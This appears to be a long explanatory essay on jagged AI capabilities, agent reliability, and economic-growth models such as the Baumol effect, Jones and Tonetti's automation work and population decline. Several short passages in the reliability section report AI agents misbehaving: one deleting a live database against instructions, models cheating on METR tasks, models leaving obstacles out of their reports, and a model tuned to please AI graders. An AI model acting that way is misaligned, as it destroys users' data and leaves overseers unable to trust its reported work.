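A reliable checker makes even unreliable attempts useful. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. With 10,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99.99% (1 − 0.999^10,000), and the checker will find it. At the same success rate, 10,000 plans for reorganising a hospital would include about ten good ones, but someone would have to work out which they were. AI can therefore be superhuman at proofs and of little use for planning, even if each attempt is equally likely to be right on both tasks.

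Training data are uneven too. Programmers have put huge amounts of code online, along with tests and discussions of what went wrong, but nobody writes down most of what an experienced nurse notices about a patient. Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* lists such tacit knowledge among the obstacles that the next model release won't remove. Physical skills are also hard to record, since a video of someone folding a shirt doesn't show how hard they pull on the cloth. But robots are improving quickly. According to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 41% on the robotics benchmark Ember-0, where the previous record was 20%.

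### How small errors add up

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete a task with 100 independent steps, all of which must be right, only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). With 1,000 steps, its chance of success is about 1 in 23,000.

This calculation assumes that the agent never corrects itself. In practice, a programmer who makes a typing mistake often sees an error message and fixes it, and so does a coding agent. Let p be the chance that an attempt at a step is right and d the chance that the agent notices when it is wrong. If the agent tries again whenever it notices an error, the step ends up right with probability

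p ÷ (1 − (1 − p) × d)

With p = 0.99 and d = 0.9, this is about 99.9%, so catching nine out of ten errors has almost the same effect as making a tenth as many.

| Share of errors the agent notices | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

To keep the same chance of success on a task ten times as long, an agent has to leave about a tenth as many errors uncorrected per step.

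The formula overstates how much retrying helps, because it assumes that a new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. METR tested an agent running GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only on the tasks with mixed results, and only if the agent can undo its mistake. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which an AI assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

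### How reliable are AI agents?

Standard benchmarks give the same 70% score to an agent that succeeds every time on 70% of tasks and to one that has a 30% chance of failing at any task. A company can give the first agent the tasks it always completes and keep the others, but the second is much harder to use without supervision.

Rabanser and colleagues, a Princeton team that includes Narayanan, measure the difference with a consistency score. For each task they calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed, and average the results. Over many attempts, the agent that always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks would score 1, and the agent that fails at random would score 0.16.

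The team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, one made up of research tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and one that simulates customer service for an airline. The agents attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, introduced technical faults and asked the agents how confident they were in their work. Narayanan said in his keynote that accuracy rose dramatically over the period, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

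The improvement was uneven. Newer models were better at estimating how often they would be right, and they broke fewer rules. But they were still inconsistent from one attempt to the next, and on the research tasks they had become no better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. Most models handled technical faults well, but many did worse when the team reworded a request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

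Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and the team tried only one agent setup on each. Narayanan and Kapoor also have a stake in the result, since unreliability is part of their case for slow change. And an agent can't be very inconsistent on tasks it has nearly mastered. If it succeeds in 95% of its attempts, its consistency score must be at least 0.81, and at 99% the score must be at least 0.96.

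METR's measurements suggest that reliability follows capability after a delay. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, fits a curve to each model's results, and finds the task length at which the model would succeed 50% or 80% of the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives both figures from METR's data.

| Model | Release | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
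| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

The task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time is between a quarter and a tenth of the length at which they succeed 50% of the time. If agents made errors at a steady rate, the ratio would be about a third (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 = 0.32). The wider gap suggests that tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for AI, as expected if its abilities are jagged.

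From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Mythos Preview, the 80% length grew almost fourfold in five months, roughly as fast as the 50% length. At METR's estimated pace of one doubling about every 130 days, the 80% length would take about 11 months to grow from 3.1 hours to 17.4. Reaching 17.4 hours with 99% reliability would take about three years at the same pace. METR's curve for Mythos Preview implies that halving a task's length multiplies the odds of success by about 1.7, and continuing the curve to 99% gives a current task length of only three and a half minutes.

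This is a rough extrapolation. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result, but METR expects the trend to be similar. Even the 50% figures are uncertain. METR (2026) reports that fixing one mistake in the analysis lowered them by up to 20% for recent models. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours.

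Cheating has made newer models even harder to measure. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task it could complete half the time was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded attempts that involved cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. Its tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents do substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole, and METR expects the length of task they can manage to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

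People can delegate work more safely if an agent reports its own failures, and newer models don't always do this better than older ones. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests, these models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the release's safety document, covers the problem in a section called "Blocker Deception". OpenAI found that extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduced the omissions. But until they are rare, someone has to check that the work an agent reports as finished is actually finished.

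### A world of specialised services

The engineer Eric Drexler described one way to organise such a world in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He called it Comprehensive AI Services. People would use many AI services, each doing a particular task with limited time and resources and then delivering the result. One service might design a bridge, and another might check the design for flaws. Each could be superhuman at its own task, but no single general agent would pursue long-term goals of its own, and people would decide what to build.

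Drexler used "comprehensive" to mean that the services could eventually cover every kind of task, including developing new services, so his world could still go through a decisive transition. A jagged plateau, where the gaps last, could be organised in the same way, but people would do the work for which services were missing or too unreliable.

In such a world, the cost of checking would largely determine where people worked. Suppose AI does a job for $1 but gets it wrong 5% of the time, while a person does it correctly for $100. Checking the AI's work costs $20, and redoing the faulty 5% adds an average of $5, for a total of $25 per job. Checking is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than $500, because 5% of $500 is $25. If a mistake would cost less, a company would let the AI work alone. If checking costs $95 or more, as it might when a doctor has to examine the patient again,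 a person may as well do the whole job.

More reliable AI would need fewer checkers. If the error rate fell to 0.5%, checking would be worthwhile only for mistakes that cost more than about $4,100. People would still check bridges and cancer diagnoses, but no longer most invoices.

Narayanan thinks that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: it can be general-purpose, work in high-stakes settings and run without human supervision. Coding assistants have spread despite their mistakes because a programmer can review the code before anyone uses it. A customer service agent that issues refunds on its own has no such reviewer. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest could be a useful assistant but shouldn't work alone.

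However, competition may favour general agents over separate services. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that an AI that acts on its own has economic advantages over one that only advises people, because it doesn't have to wait for them and can choose what to learn from. AI companies have mostly moved in this direction. They sell general-purpose models that can write software, search the web and answer customers, and some now sell personal agents. Separate services would last only if general agents remained too unreliable for important work, or if governments and companies kept them out of it.

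### Would the gaps last?

Some well-known gaps have closed quickly. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark uses unfamiliar games to test whether AI can learn in new surroundings. GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of the levels, according to a statement from the ARC Prize Foundation that OpenAI published.

AI is also improving at some of the behaviour that makes an agent safe to leave unsupervised. In GDPx benchmark results relayed by Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% for alignment, four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where it asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. The score still leaves a lot of room for failure, but the model improved here even though it more often left obstacles out of its reports.

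Companies can also pay to close a gap. If AI handles insurance claims badly, a developer can hire experienced claims handlers to work through thousands of cases, explain their decisions and grade the model's attempts. This is worth doing if closing the gap would earn more than the data costs. The remaining gaps would tend to be in work that is too rare to justify the expense, such as repairing one factory's unusual machines, or too hard to grade. AI that could do AI research might find ways to learn from far fewer examples, which could close many of the gaps in rare work at once.

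But gaps can also reopen. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than earlier models at asking focused questions and keeping track of a user's original request. Mowshowitz says its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, a problem he had thought AI was past. He adds that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. If training against automatic graders is the cause, such training can make a model better at the graded task and worse at understanding the person who set it.

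New gaps also appear because people give better agents longer tasks. A company that trusts an agent with a day's work will try giving it a month's, and an error rate that was acceptable over 100 steps can ruin a task of 1,000. This pattern could keep people in supervisory jobs for a long time. It is a weak reason to expect a plateau, though, because AI that could finish month-long projects alone but failed at year-long ones would already do a large share of the economy's work.

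A lasting gap is more likely in work without a clear measure of success. A head teacher may not know for years whether a new way of teaching worked, and even then the pupils might have done well for other reasons. Developers can pay experts to rate a model's proposals, but the model may learn to make proposals that impress the experts without helping the pupils.

But people learn to run schools from the same slow, ambiguous feedback. An AI that learned from experience as efficiently as a person could presumably learn to do it too, and its copies could share what they learned from thousands of schools. The world would therefore stay jagged permanently only if AI remained a much less efficient learner than people, or if people reserved such work for themselves. Today's models probably are less efficient, since they train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but this is a limitation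 of current methods that researchers are trying to overcome.

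## Why might very capable AI leave economic growth close to its old rate?

Even if AI becomes very good at most work, the economy might not grow much faster, because output also depends on whatever stays scarce. For example, a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but Jones points out that nobody is 100 million times more productive. A person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can invert it almost instantly.

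### The Baumol effect

The economist William Baumol described the mechanism in 1967. When productivity rises quickly in one part of the economy and slowly in another, the slow part becomes more expensive and takes up a growing share of spending. Economists call this the Baumol effect, or Baumol's cost disease.

In a simple example, an economy has 100 workers who either make goods or care for people. At first, each worker produces one unit of goods or care a year. Everyone wants goods and care in equal amounts, so 50 workers do each job. Better machines then make goods workers ten times as productive, and later ten times as productive again, while care workers' productivity stays the same.

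| Goods per worker | Workers in goods | Workers in care | Units of each produced | Price of care, in goods | Care's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 91 | 91 | 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 1 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 99% |

Care becomes more expensive even though carers work as they did before, because employers have to match the higher wages that carers could earn making goods.

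The first tenfold improvement in goods productivity raises living standards by 82%, but the second raises them by only 9%. Even if goods took no labor to make, living standards could at most double from their original level, because 100 workers can't provide more than 100 units of care.

Growth slows for the same reason. In this example, the economy's growth rate is productivity growth in goods multiplied by the share of spending that goes to goods. If productivity in goods keeps rising by 10% a year, the economy grows by 5% a year at the start, 0.9% after the first tenfold improvement and 0.1% after the second.

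### How much can unlimited software add?

Buyers rarely insist on fixed proportions. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how readily they substitute one input for another. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, buyers use about σ% more of it relative to the other. With σ = 0, proportions are fixed, as in the example. With σ = 1, the extra quantity offsets the lower price, so each input's share of spending stays the same. With σ below 1, an input that becomes cheaper takes a smaller share of spending, and every task is a potential weak link.

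Economists often use a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution. Let X be the tasks that AI will supply without limit, Z all the other tasks and Y total output:

Y^r = a × X^r + b × Z^r, where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The constants a and b reflect how important each group of tasks is. If σ is below 1, r is negative, and this leads to a simple result:

1. In a competitive economy, each group's share of costs equals its share of the right-hand side. If X has a cost share of s, then b × Z^r = (1 − s) × Y^r.
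2. Now let X grow without limit. Because r is negative, X^r shrinks to zero, which leaves only the term for Z. If Z stays the same, the new output satisfies (new Y)^r = (1 − s) × Y^r.
3. Raising both sides to the power 1 ÷ r, which equals −σ ÷ (1 − σ), gives the gain:

new Y ÷ old Y = (1 − s)^(−σ ÷ (1 − σ))

If σ is one half, this is 1 ÷ (1 − s). Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so Jones and Tonetti calculate that an unlimited supply of perfect software would make the country only about 2% richer (1 ÷ 0.98). Larger shares produce larger gains, but the result depends heavily on σ.

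| Cost share of the tasks AI supplies without limit | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 times | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| One half | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |

Jones has also considered AI that replaces all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of the economy's inputs. According to Conversable Economist, he found that GDP would rise by 19%, which matches the table's result for σ = 0.2.

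These gains happen once. If they doubled output over 25 years, growth would be about 2.8 percentage points higher during those years and would then fall back.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it keeps Z fixed. If AI did half of all work for nothing, the people who used to do it could help with the other half. If they did it as well as the people already there, Z would double, and with σ = 0.3 total output would rise 2.7-fold instead of 1.3-fold. That is the most favourable case, since people can't quickly become good at very different work, such as an accountant becoming an electrician. But even a 2.7-fold rise over 25 years would add only about 4 percentage points a year to growth, which is a lot by historical standards but far from explosive.

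The best evidence that σ is below 1 comes from how firms have used machines and workers in the past. Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. In their model these figures are upper limits for σ, because firms can also respond to prices by automating more tasks. Information technology's share of American business income is also consistent with a σ below 1. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computers could easily have replaced other inputs, their share should have kept rising. But this evidence comes from machines with narrow uses, and AI that can learn most jobs might be a much closer substitute for people.

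### From Baumol to models of AI

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) applied Baumol's idea to AI. They argued that growth is limited by what is essential but hard to improve, not by what people already do well. This could explain why growth stayed steady through more than a century of automation. They also recognised that growth could explode if AI fully automated both production and research.

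William Nordhaus's 2021 paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* tested whether computing was about to cause explosive economic growth. The answer depends largely on how easily computing can replace other inputs, and the economist's tests suggested that such growth wasn't near.

Estimates for the AI of the early 2020s were lower still. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would add at most 0.66% to total factor productivity over ten years. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) explains that he then lowered this to less than 0.53%, because AI has trouble learning tasks that depend on context and have no objective measure of success. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and arrived at about 0.7 percentage points *a year*, roughly ten times as much. AI can now do far more than it could in 2024, so Acemoglu's number is mostly of historical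 interest, but the hard-to-learn tasks he identified are still good candidates for weak links.

Jones and Tonetti went further by measuring how much automation contributed to past growth. In their model, output requires many tasks, with σ = 0.3 between them. People or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. A firm therefore switches to machines at the moment when they cost the same as workers, so switching brings no immediate gain in productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep getting better and people improve slowly. This gives a simple equation:

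productivity growth = baseline + machines' share of costs × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline is the growth that comes from people improving and from other sources. For American private business since 1950, it has been about −0.1% a year. Machines earned 35% of income on average and improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Productivity therefore grew about 1.2% a year (−0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6).

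They then asked what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving as fast as they actually did. The tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap that the machines' share of income would have fallen to almost nothing, instead of rising to 42%. Further improvements would then hardly have mattered, and productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87% lower. If this is right, AI will have to keep taking over new tasks to do much for long-run growth, because getting better at what it can already do will add little.

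The 87% is uncertain because no statistics exist on what share of tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti instead had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when firms automated them. In an earlier draft, they called this the key "weak link" in their results. By the tool's estimate, machines did a third of private business tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. If the true rate was half that, the minimum gap between the improvement of machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the data no longer show that automation drove growth.

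The result also depends on the year the freeze starts. Freezing automation in individual industries in 1987 would have cut their productivity growth by between 20% (computers) and 57% (motor vehicles). *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk the researchers gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti added research to the model to simulate the future. New ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks, including research tasks. Output rises, and some of it pays for more research. This loop accelerates growth, but weak links slow the acceleration.

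If automation continues as it has since 1950, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. In the simulation based on the computer industry, which Jones later named "Moore's Law everywhere", machines improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. In the results Jones showed in May 2026, growth rises from 4.7% a year in 2020 to 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. Growth then explodes unless some essential tasks always need people. The dates aren't literal, since actual growth in 2020 was far below 4.7%, but the simulation shows that even very fast progress would take decades to overcome the weak links.

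Jones and Tonetti have changed their numbers several times. In January 2026, they used σ = 0.5, and freezing automation removed 134% of past productivity growth, so productivity would have fallen. The March draft's σ of 0.3 lowered this to 87%. The extra income in 2060 went from 19% in January to 13% in March and 15% in May. The revisions kept the slow start but changed the long-run result. In January, growth on the main path eventually exploded. In March, it slowly approached 19% a year, and only if the population keeps growing by 1% a year. They called the March draft's numbers preliminary and published a newer version through the National Bureau of Economic Research in November 2026.

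### If machines can do everything

Weak links limit growth only as long as they exist. Doubling the number of machines today doesn't double output, because there aren't enough people to work with them. If machines could do every task, including research and building more machines, that limit would disappear.

Suppose each dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year, society reinvests 20% of output, and 5% of the capital wears out each year. Jones and Tonetti use roughly these values. The capital stock then grows by 3% a year (0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05). If better technology raised output to $1.60 per dollar of capital, the stock would grow by 27% a year, and the rate would keep rising as machines improved. In the equations, income becomes infinite within a finite time, though in reality a physical limit would stop growth first.

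The result is different if people always have to do even a few essential tasks. When Jones and Tonetti assume that 3% of tasks can never be automated, growth first speeds up and then falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at a task. An economy permanently held back by such weak links would therefore be much richer than today's but grow more slowly than 2% a year.

If automation continues at its historical pace, a permanent plateau and an eventual explosion in growth look the same for about 75 years, so we couldn't tell from decades of ordinary growth which path we were on.

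### Which weak links could last?

Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may still do several tasks for decades, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building or helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. Automating these tasks depends on robots and on trust, and both could improve. Other limits on growth depend less on what machines can do.

| Possible weak link | Why it could last | How the economy might get round it |
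|---|---|---|
| Land | Nobody can make much more of it | Build taller, move elsewhere, grow food on less land |
| Energy | Power stations and grids take years to build | Build them faster, use less energy per unit of output |
| Physical experiments | Patients, crops and materials take time to respond | Run more trials at once, replace some with simulations |
| Law | Governments can require a human doctor, judge or owner | Change the law, or move to a country without it |
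| Preference for people | Customers may want a human teacher, priest or footballer | Tastes may change |

Of these, only land has a nearly fixed supply, but an essential input can limit growth even when its supply is growing. If σ is low and energy supply grows by 5% a year, output can't grow much faster than 5% for long unless the economy also becomes more efficient at using energy.

Human checking of AI's work could be another lasting weak link. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that even if AI did 99% of the work, explosive growth would not occur if the remaining 1% were essential human oversight. This depends on people continuing to insist on oversight. A company that let its AI check itself would grow faster than more cautious competitors, at least until a serious failure.

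It also matters which industries contain the weak link. If customers insist on human nurses and teachers, spending will shift towards them, and measured growth may stay low. But mines, power stations and robot factories don't need nurses or teachers. If machines could run those industries without people, their output could grow explosively while GDP rose slowly, because their products would become cheap and count for less in GDP. Whoever controlled those industries might gain enormous military power. A preference for human service could therefore keep growth at its old rate without preventing a decisive transition. A weak link could prevent one only if it slowed down the machines that build other machines.

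Limited land and energy could also hold growth down after AI had taken over nearly all human work, but that world would already have gone through a decisive transition.

### Could AI break the pattern?

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, accepts much of the model but thinks automation will become much faster. He expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by around the end of this decade, and the economy to grow at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, would barely show the effects of machines that can learn many different tasks.

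A formula from their model shows how much faster automation would have to be. As long as machines' share of income stays about the same, income per person grows by roughly

improvement of people + x ÷ (1 − σ)

where x is the percentage of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. The table uses σ = 0.3 and assumes that people improve by 0.5% a year.

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Time to halve the tasks people do | Growth per year |
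|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (the historical rate) | 41 years | 2.9% |
| 5% | 14 years | 7.6% |
| 10% | 7 years | 15% |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 29% |

Explosive growth would require automation about twelve times as fast as in the past. AI that can do most tasks wouldn't be enough, because the formula counts the tasks that machines actually do across the economy. Even if robots could do any job in 2030, companies would still have to build huge numbers of them, and customers and regulators would have to accept them. That makes McCluskey's dates look too early. But a smaller increase in the rate of automation could still break with history. If the economy grew 10% a year, it would double about every seven years.

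*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model in which speed matters. In that model, a growth explosion is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

σ could also be higher than past data suggest, because companies can redesign their work to avoid a weak link. Online shops, for instance, didn't build a robot shop assistant. They changed shopping so that customers no longer needed one. If σ reached 1, no task would be essential, and an unlimited supply of any one task would in theory be enough for unlimited output. But companies have had half a century to redesign their work around computers, and information technology still earns a falling share of income. Some redesign is therefore already included in the historical estimates, and it hasn't been enough to bring σ close to 1.

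Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that machines in the model improve at all tasks together, although companies have strong reasons to focus on the bottlenecks. Bottlenecks are expensive, so whoever removes one can make a lot of money. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds something similar in a model where machines learn from data. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, investment flows to the tasks with the least data, and the economy can eventually automate everything. One reply is that inventors have always had this incentive, yet growth stayed at 2%. But they have never had a tool that they could apply to almost any cognitive problem.

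Coey also suggests counting AI agents as digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment rather than births. This would remove the shortage of people wherever a digital worker could do the whole job, but would help less with physical work unless robots also improved. He adds that AI might make people better at bottleneck tasks without replacing them, as when it helps a nurse spot an infection early. The model rules this out because it treats people and machines as alternatives within each task. Coey grants that such changes are far easier to suggest than to model.

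His objection about recursive self-improvement is harder to answer, because Jones and Tonetti use a single stock of ideas for the whole economy, so AI in their model can't speed up AI research in particular. But AI research may have its own weak links, such as computing power for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the same logic to them, so the harder they are to replace with other inputs, the more they slow progress.

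Other economists and AI researchers, including Davidson, Anton Korinek and Epoch AI, have built models in which growth does explode. These models rely on AI automating both production and research, so that an economy can invest in more workers as easily as it now invests in more machines. Jones and Tonetti's model also explodes once machines can do everything, so the disagreement is mainly about how soon that could happen and whether some essential tasks will never be automated. Jones, who went on leave from Stanford in June 2026 to work for Anthropic, thinks growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links.

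It is possible to expect rapid AI progress without expecting explosive economic growth soon. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say they think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a better baseline. They note that even Anthropic's economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario. They deliberately make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

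## What if AI stalls while research gets harder and populations shrink?

Over a century or more, growth might fall below its old rate. Ideas have become harder to find, but growth has held up because the number of researchers kept rising. If the world's population shrinks and AI stops improving, research effort could start to fall.

### Falling research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much growth each researcher produces:

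research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

For the American economy as a whole, the growth rate is the average annual growth of total factor productivity (TFP) in each decade. The estimated number of researchers is investment in research and other intellectual property divided by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This is roughly how many highly educated people the money could have hired.

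In the 2017 working version of their paper, Bloom and colleagues found that US research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen 41-fold, or 5.1% a year. At that rate, the United States has to double its research effort about every 14 years to keep growth steady.

These totals could be misleading. If an economy has ten times as many researchers but also ten times as many kinds of product, each product still gets the same number of researchers, and their productivity may not have changed. Bloom and colleagues therefore also studied individual technologies and firms.

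| What they studied | Yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|
| Density of computer chips | 6.8% |
| Crop yields from better seeds | about 5% |
| Deaths from cancer and heart disease | about 5% |
| Individual American firms, on average | about 10% |

Computer chips are the clearest case of research getting harder because progress was so regular. Chip density doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, while research effort rose eighteenfold. The data on firms are weaker, though research productivity fell in more than 85% of the sample.

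The economy-wide figure depends on some debatable choices. Its measure of research spending includes films and music but leaves out foreign research that American firms use. TFP can also rise without new ideas, for instance when workers move to better-run companies. Bloom and colleagues argue that reasonable corrections wouldn't change the basic result. That is plausible for a fall as large as 41-fold, but the exact rate is much less certain.

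Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the use of steady exponential growth as the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues count an advance as one idea if it raises productivity by a fixed percentage, so each idea has to add more in absolute terms as the economy grows. They concede that a more accurate title might have been about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But even if productivity had quadrupled since the 1930s, research productivity measured in absolute gains would still have fallen about tenfold. Percentages are also the right measure for judging whether 2% growth can last.

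### When will the world's population peak?

The average woman had about five children in 1950 and has a little over two today. Rich countries need about 2.1 births per woman to keep their populations steady without migration. The world needs closer to 2.2, because more children die young in poor countries.

The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that the world's population will rise from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall slightly by 2100. It puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

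World population could peak much sooner. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, think world fertility has probably already fallen below replacement. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that they expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056. Recent births in 37 countries fell 9.3% short of the UN's projections, which is a good reason to take the earlier date seriously.

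Forecasters also disagree about whether very low fertility will recover. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) compared three forecasting systems across 130 countries and territories, 44 of which had fewer than 1.5 births per woman in 2023. The UN's central projections show nine of those 44 returning to at least that level by 2038, while a new neural network model shows none.

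The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue in their book *After the Spike* (2025) that population decline could continue long after the peak. Nothing special happens when fertility drops below two children per woman, and as long as it stays there, each generation is smaller than the last. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) looks at how many children women have over their lifetimes, because yearly birth rates also change when women only change the timing of births. *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026), a summary of their article, reports that this lifetime figure has fallen below 1.9 in 24 countries and has not returned to 2.1 in any of them.

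This is strong evidence against an automatic recovery in fertility, but it covers only a few generations. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) also considers futures in which fertility recovers. If fertility returned to replacement level, the population would eventually stop shrinking but would not regain its earlier size, so a later recovery would leave a smaller population.

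The 115 richest countries together average 1.5 births per woman. At that rate a population shrinks by about a quarter each generation, or roughly 1% a year if generations are 30 years apart.

### Why knowledge levels off

Jones asked what a permanently shrinking population would do to economic growth. In his model, everyone has some chance of finding new ideas, so research effort falls as fast as the population. If λ, the payoff to extra research effort, is 1, the result takes four steps:

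1. The idea production function is (dA/dt) ÷ A = d × L × A^(−β). Let research effort shrink at a rate η (eta), so that L = L0 × e^(−ηt), where L0 is effort today.
2. Let a be technology relative to today's level (A ÷ A0), and let g0 be today's growth rate of technology. Then (da/dt) ÷ a = g0 × e^(−ηt) × a^(−β).
3. Multiply both sides by a^β and add up the changes from today, when a = 1. This gives (a^β − 1) ÷ β = (g0 ÷ η) × (1 − e^(−ηt)).
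4. As time passes, e^(−ηt) shrinks to zero and technology approaches a ceiling:

A* ÷ A0 = (1 + β × g0 ÷ η)^(1/β)

If β is 3, and technology grows by 1% a year today while research effort falls by 1% a year, then technology can never rise above a ceiling of about 1.59 (the cube root of 4) times today's level.

A research workforce that shrinks by 1% a year forever will do only as much research in total as today's workforce would do in 100 years. With a stable population, that much research is done after 100 years, when technology reaches 1.59 times today's level, and technology continues to rise after that.

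| Years from now | Research effort falls 1% a year | Research effort stays the same | Research effort rises 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 1.43 | 1.59 | 2.72 |
| 200 | 1.53 | 1.91 | 7.39 |
| 500 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 148 |

For the first 50 years, a shrinking population does only slightly worse than a stable one. Both are far behind the last column, where research effort grows fast enough to keep technology growing at 1%. A plateau world could therefore lose most of its growth just because its population stopped rising, decades before the effects of a decline became obvious.

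In Jones's model, income per person rises in line with technology, so people would end up 59% richer than today. With other plausible values, the gain is as much as 90%, and it reaches 170% if ideas don't get harder to find at all. He calls the outcome an "Empty Planet", in which living standards stop rising while the population dwindles. Discussing the paper, the economist Sam Kortum wrote that he wasn't sure he cared if the last million people on Earth were only 2.7 times as rich as us.

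Jones doesn't present this as a forecast. It could be too optimistic, because he assumes that knowledge is never lost. If knowledge decayed at a steady rate, living standards would eventually fall. He also found that waiting too long to restore population growth can make the problem permanent. Part of the benefit of having more children is the ideas they will contribute, and that benefit shrinks as the flow of new ideas slows. After a long enough delay, even a planner who took account of everyone's welfare would no longer choose to restore population growth.

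### What could frozen AI contribute?

Even if AI never gets better than it was in December 2026, it could still make each researcher more productive. If it multiplied all research effort by m, the ceiling would rise to (1 + m × β × g0 ÷ η)^(1/β).

| AI multiplies research effort by | Technology growth at the start | Technology growth after 50 years | Final level of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help) | 1% a year | 0.28% a year | 1.59 times today's |
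| 2 | 2% a year | 0.36% a year | 1.91 times |
| 10 | 10% a year | 0.47% a year | 3.14 times |

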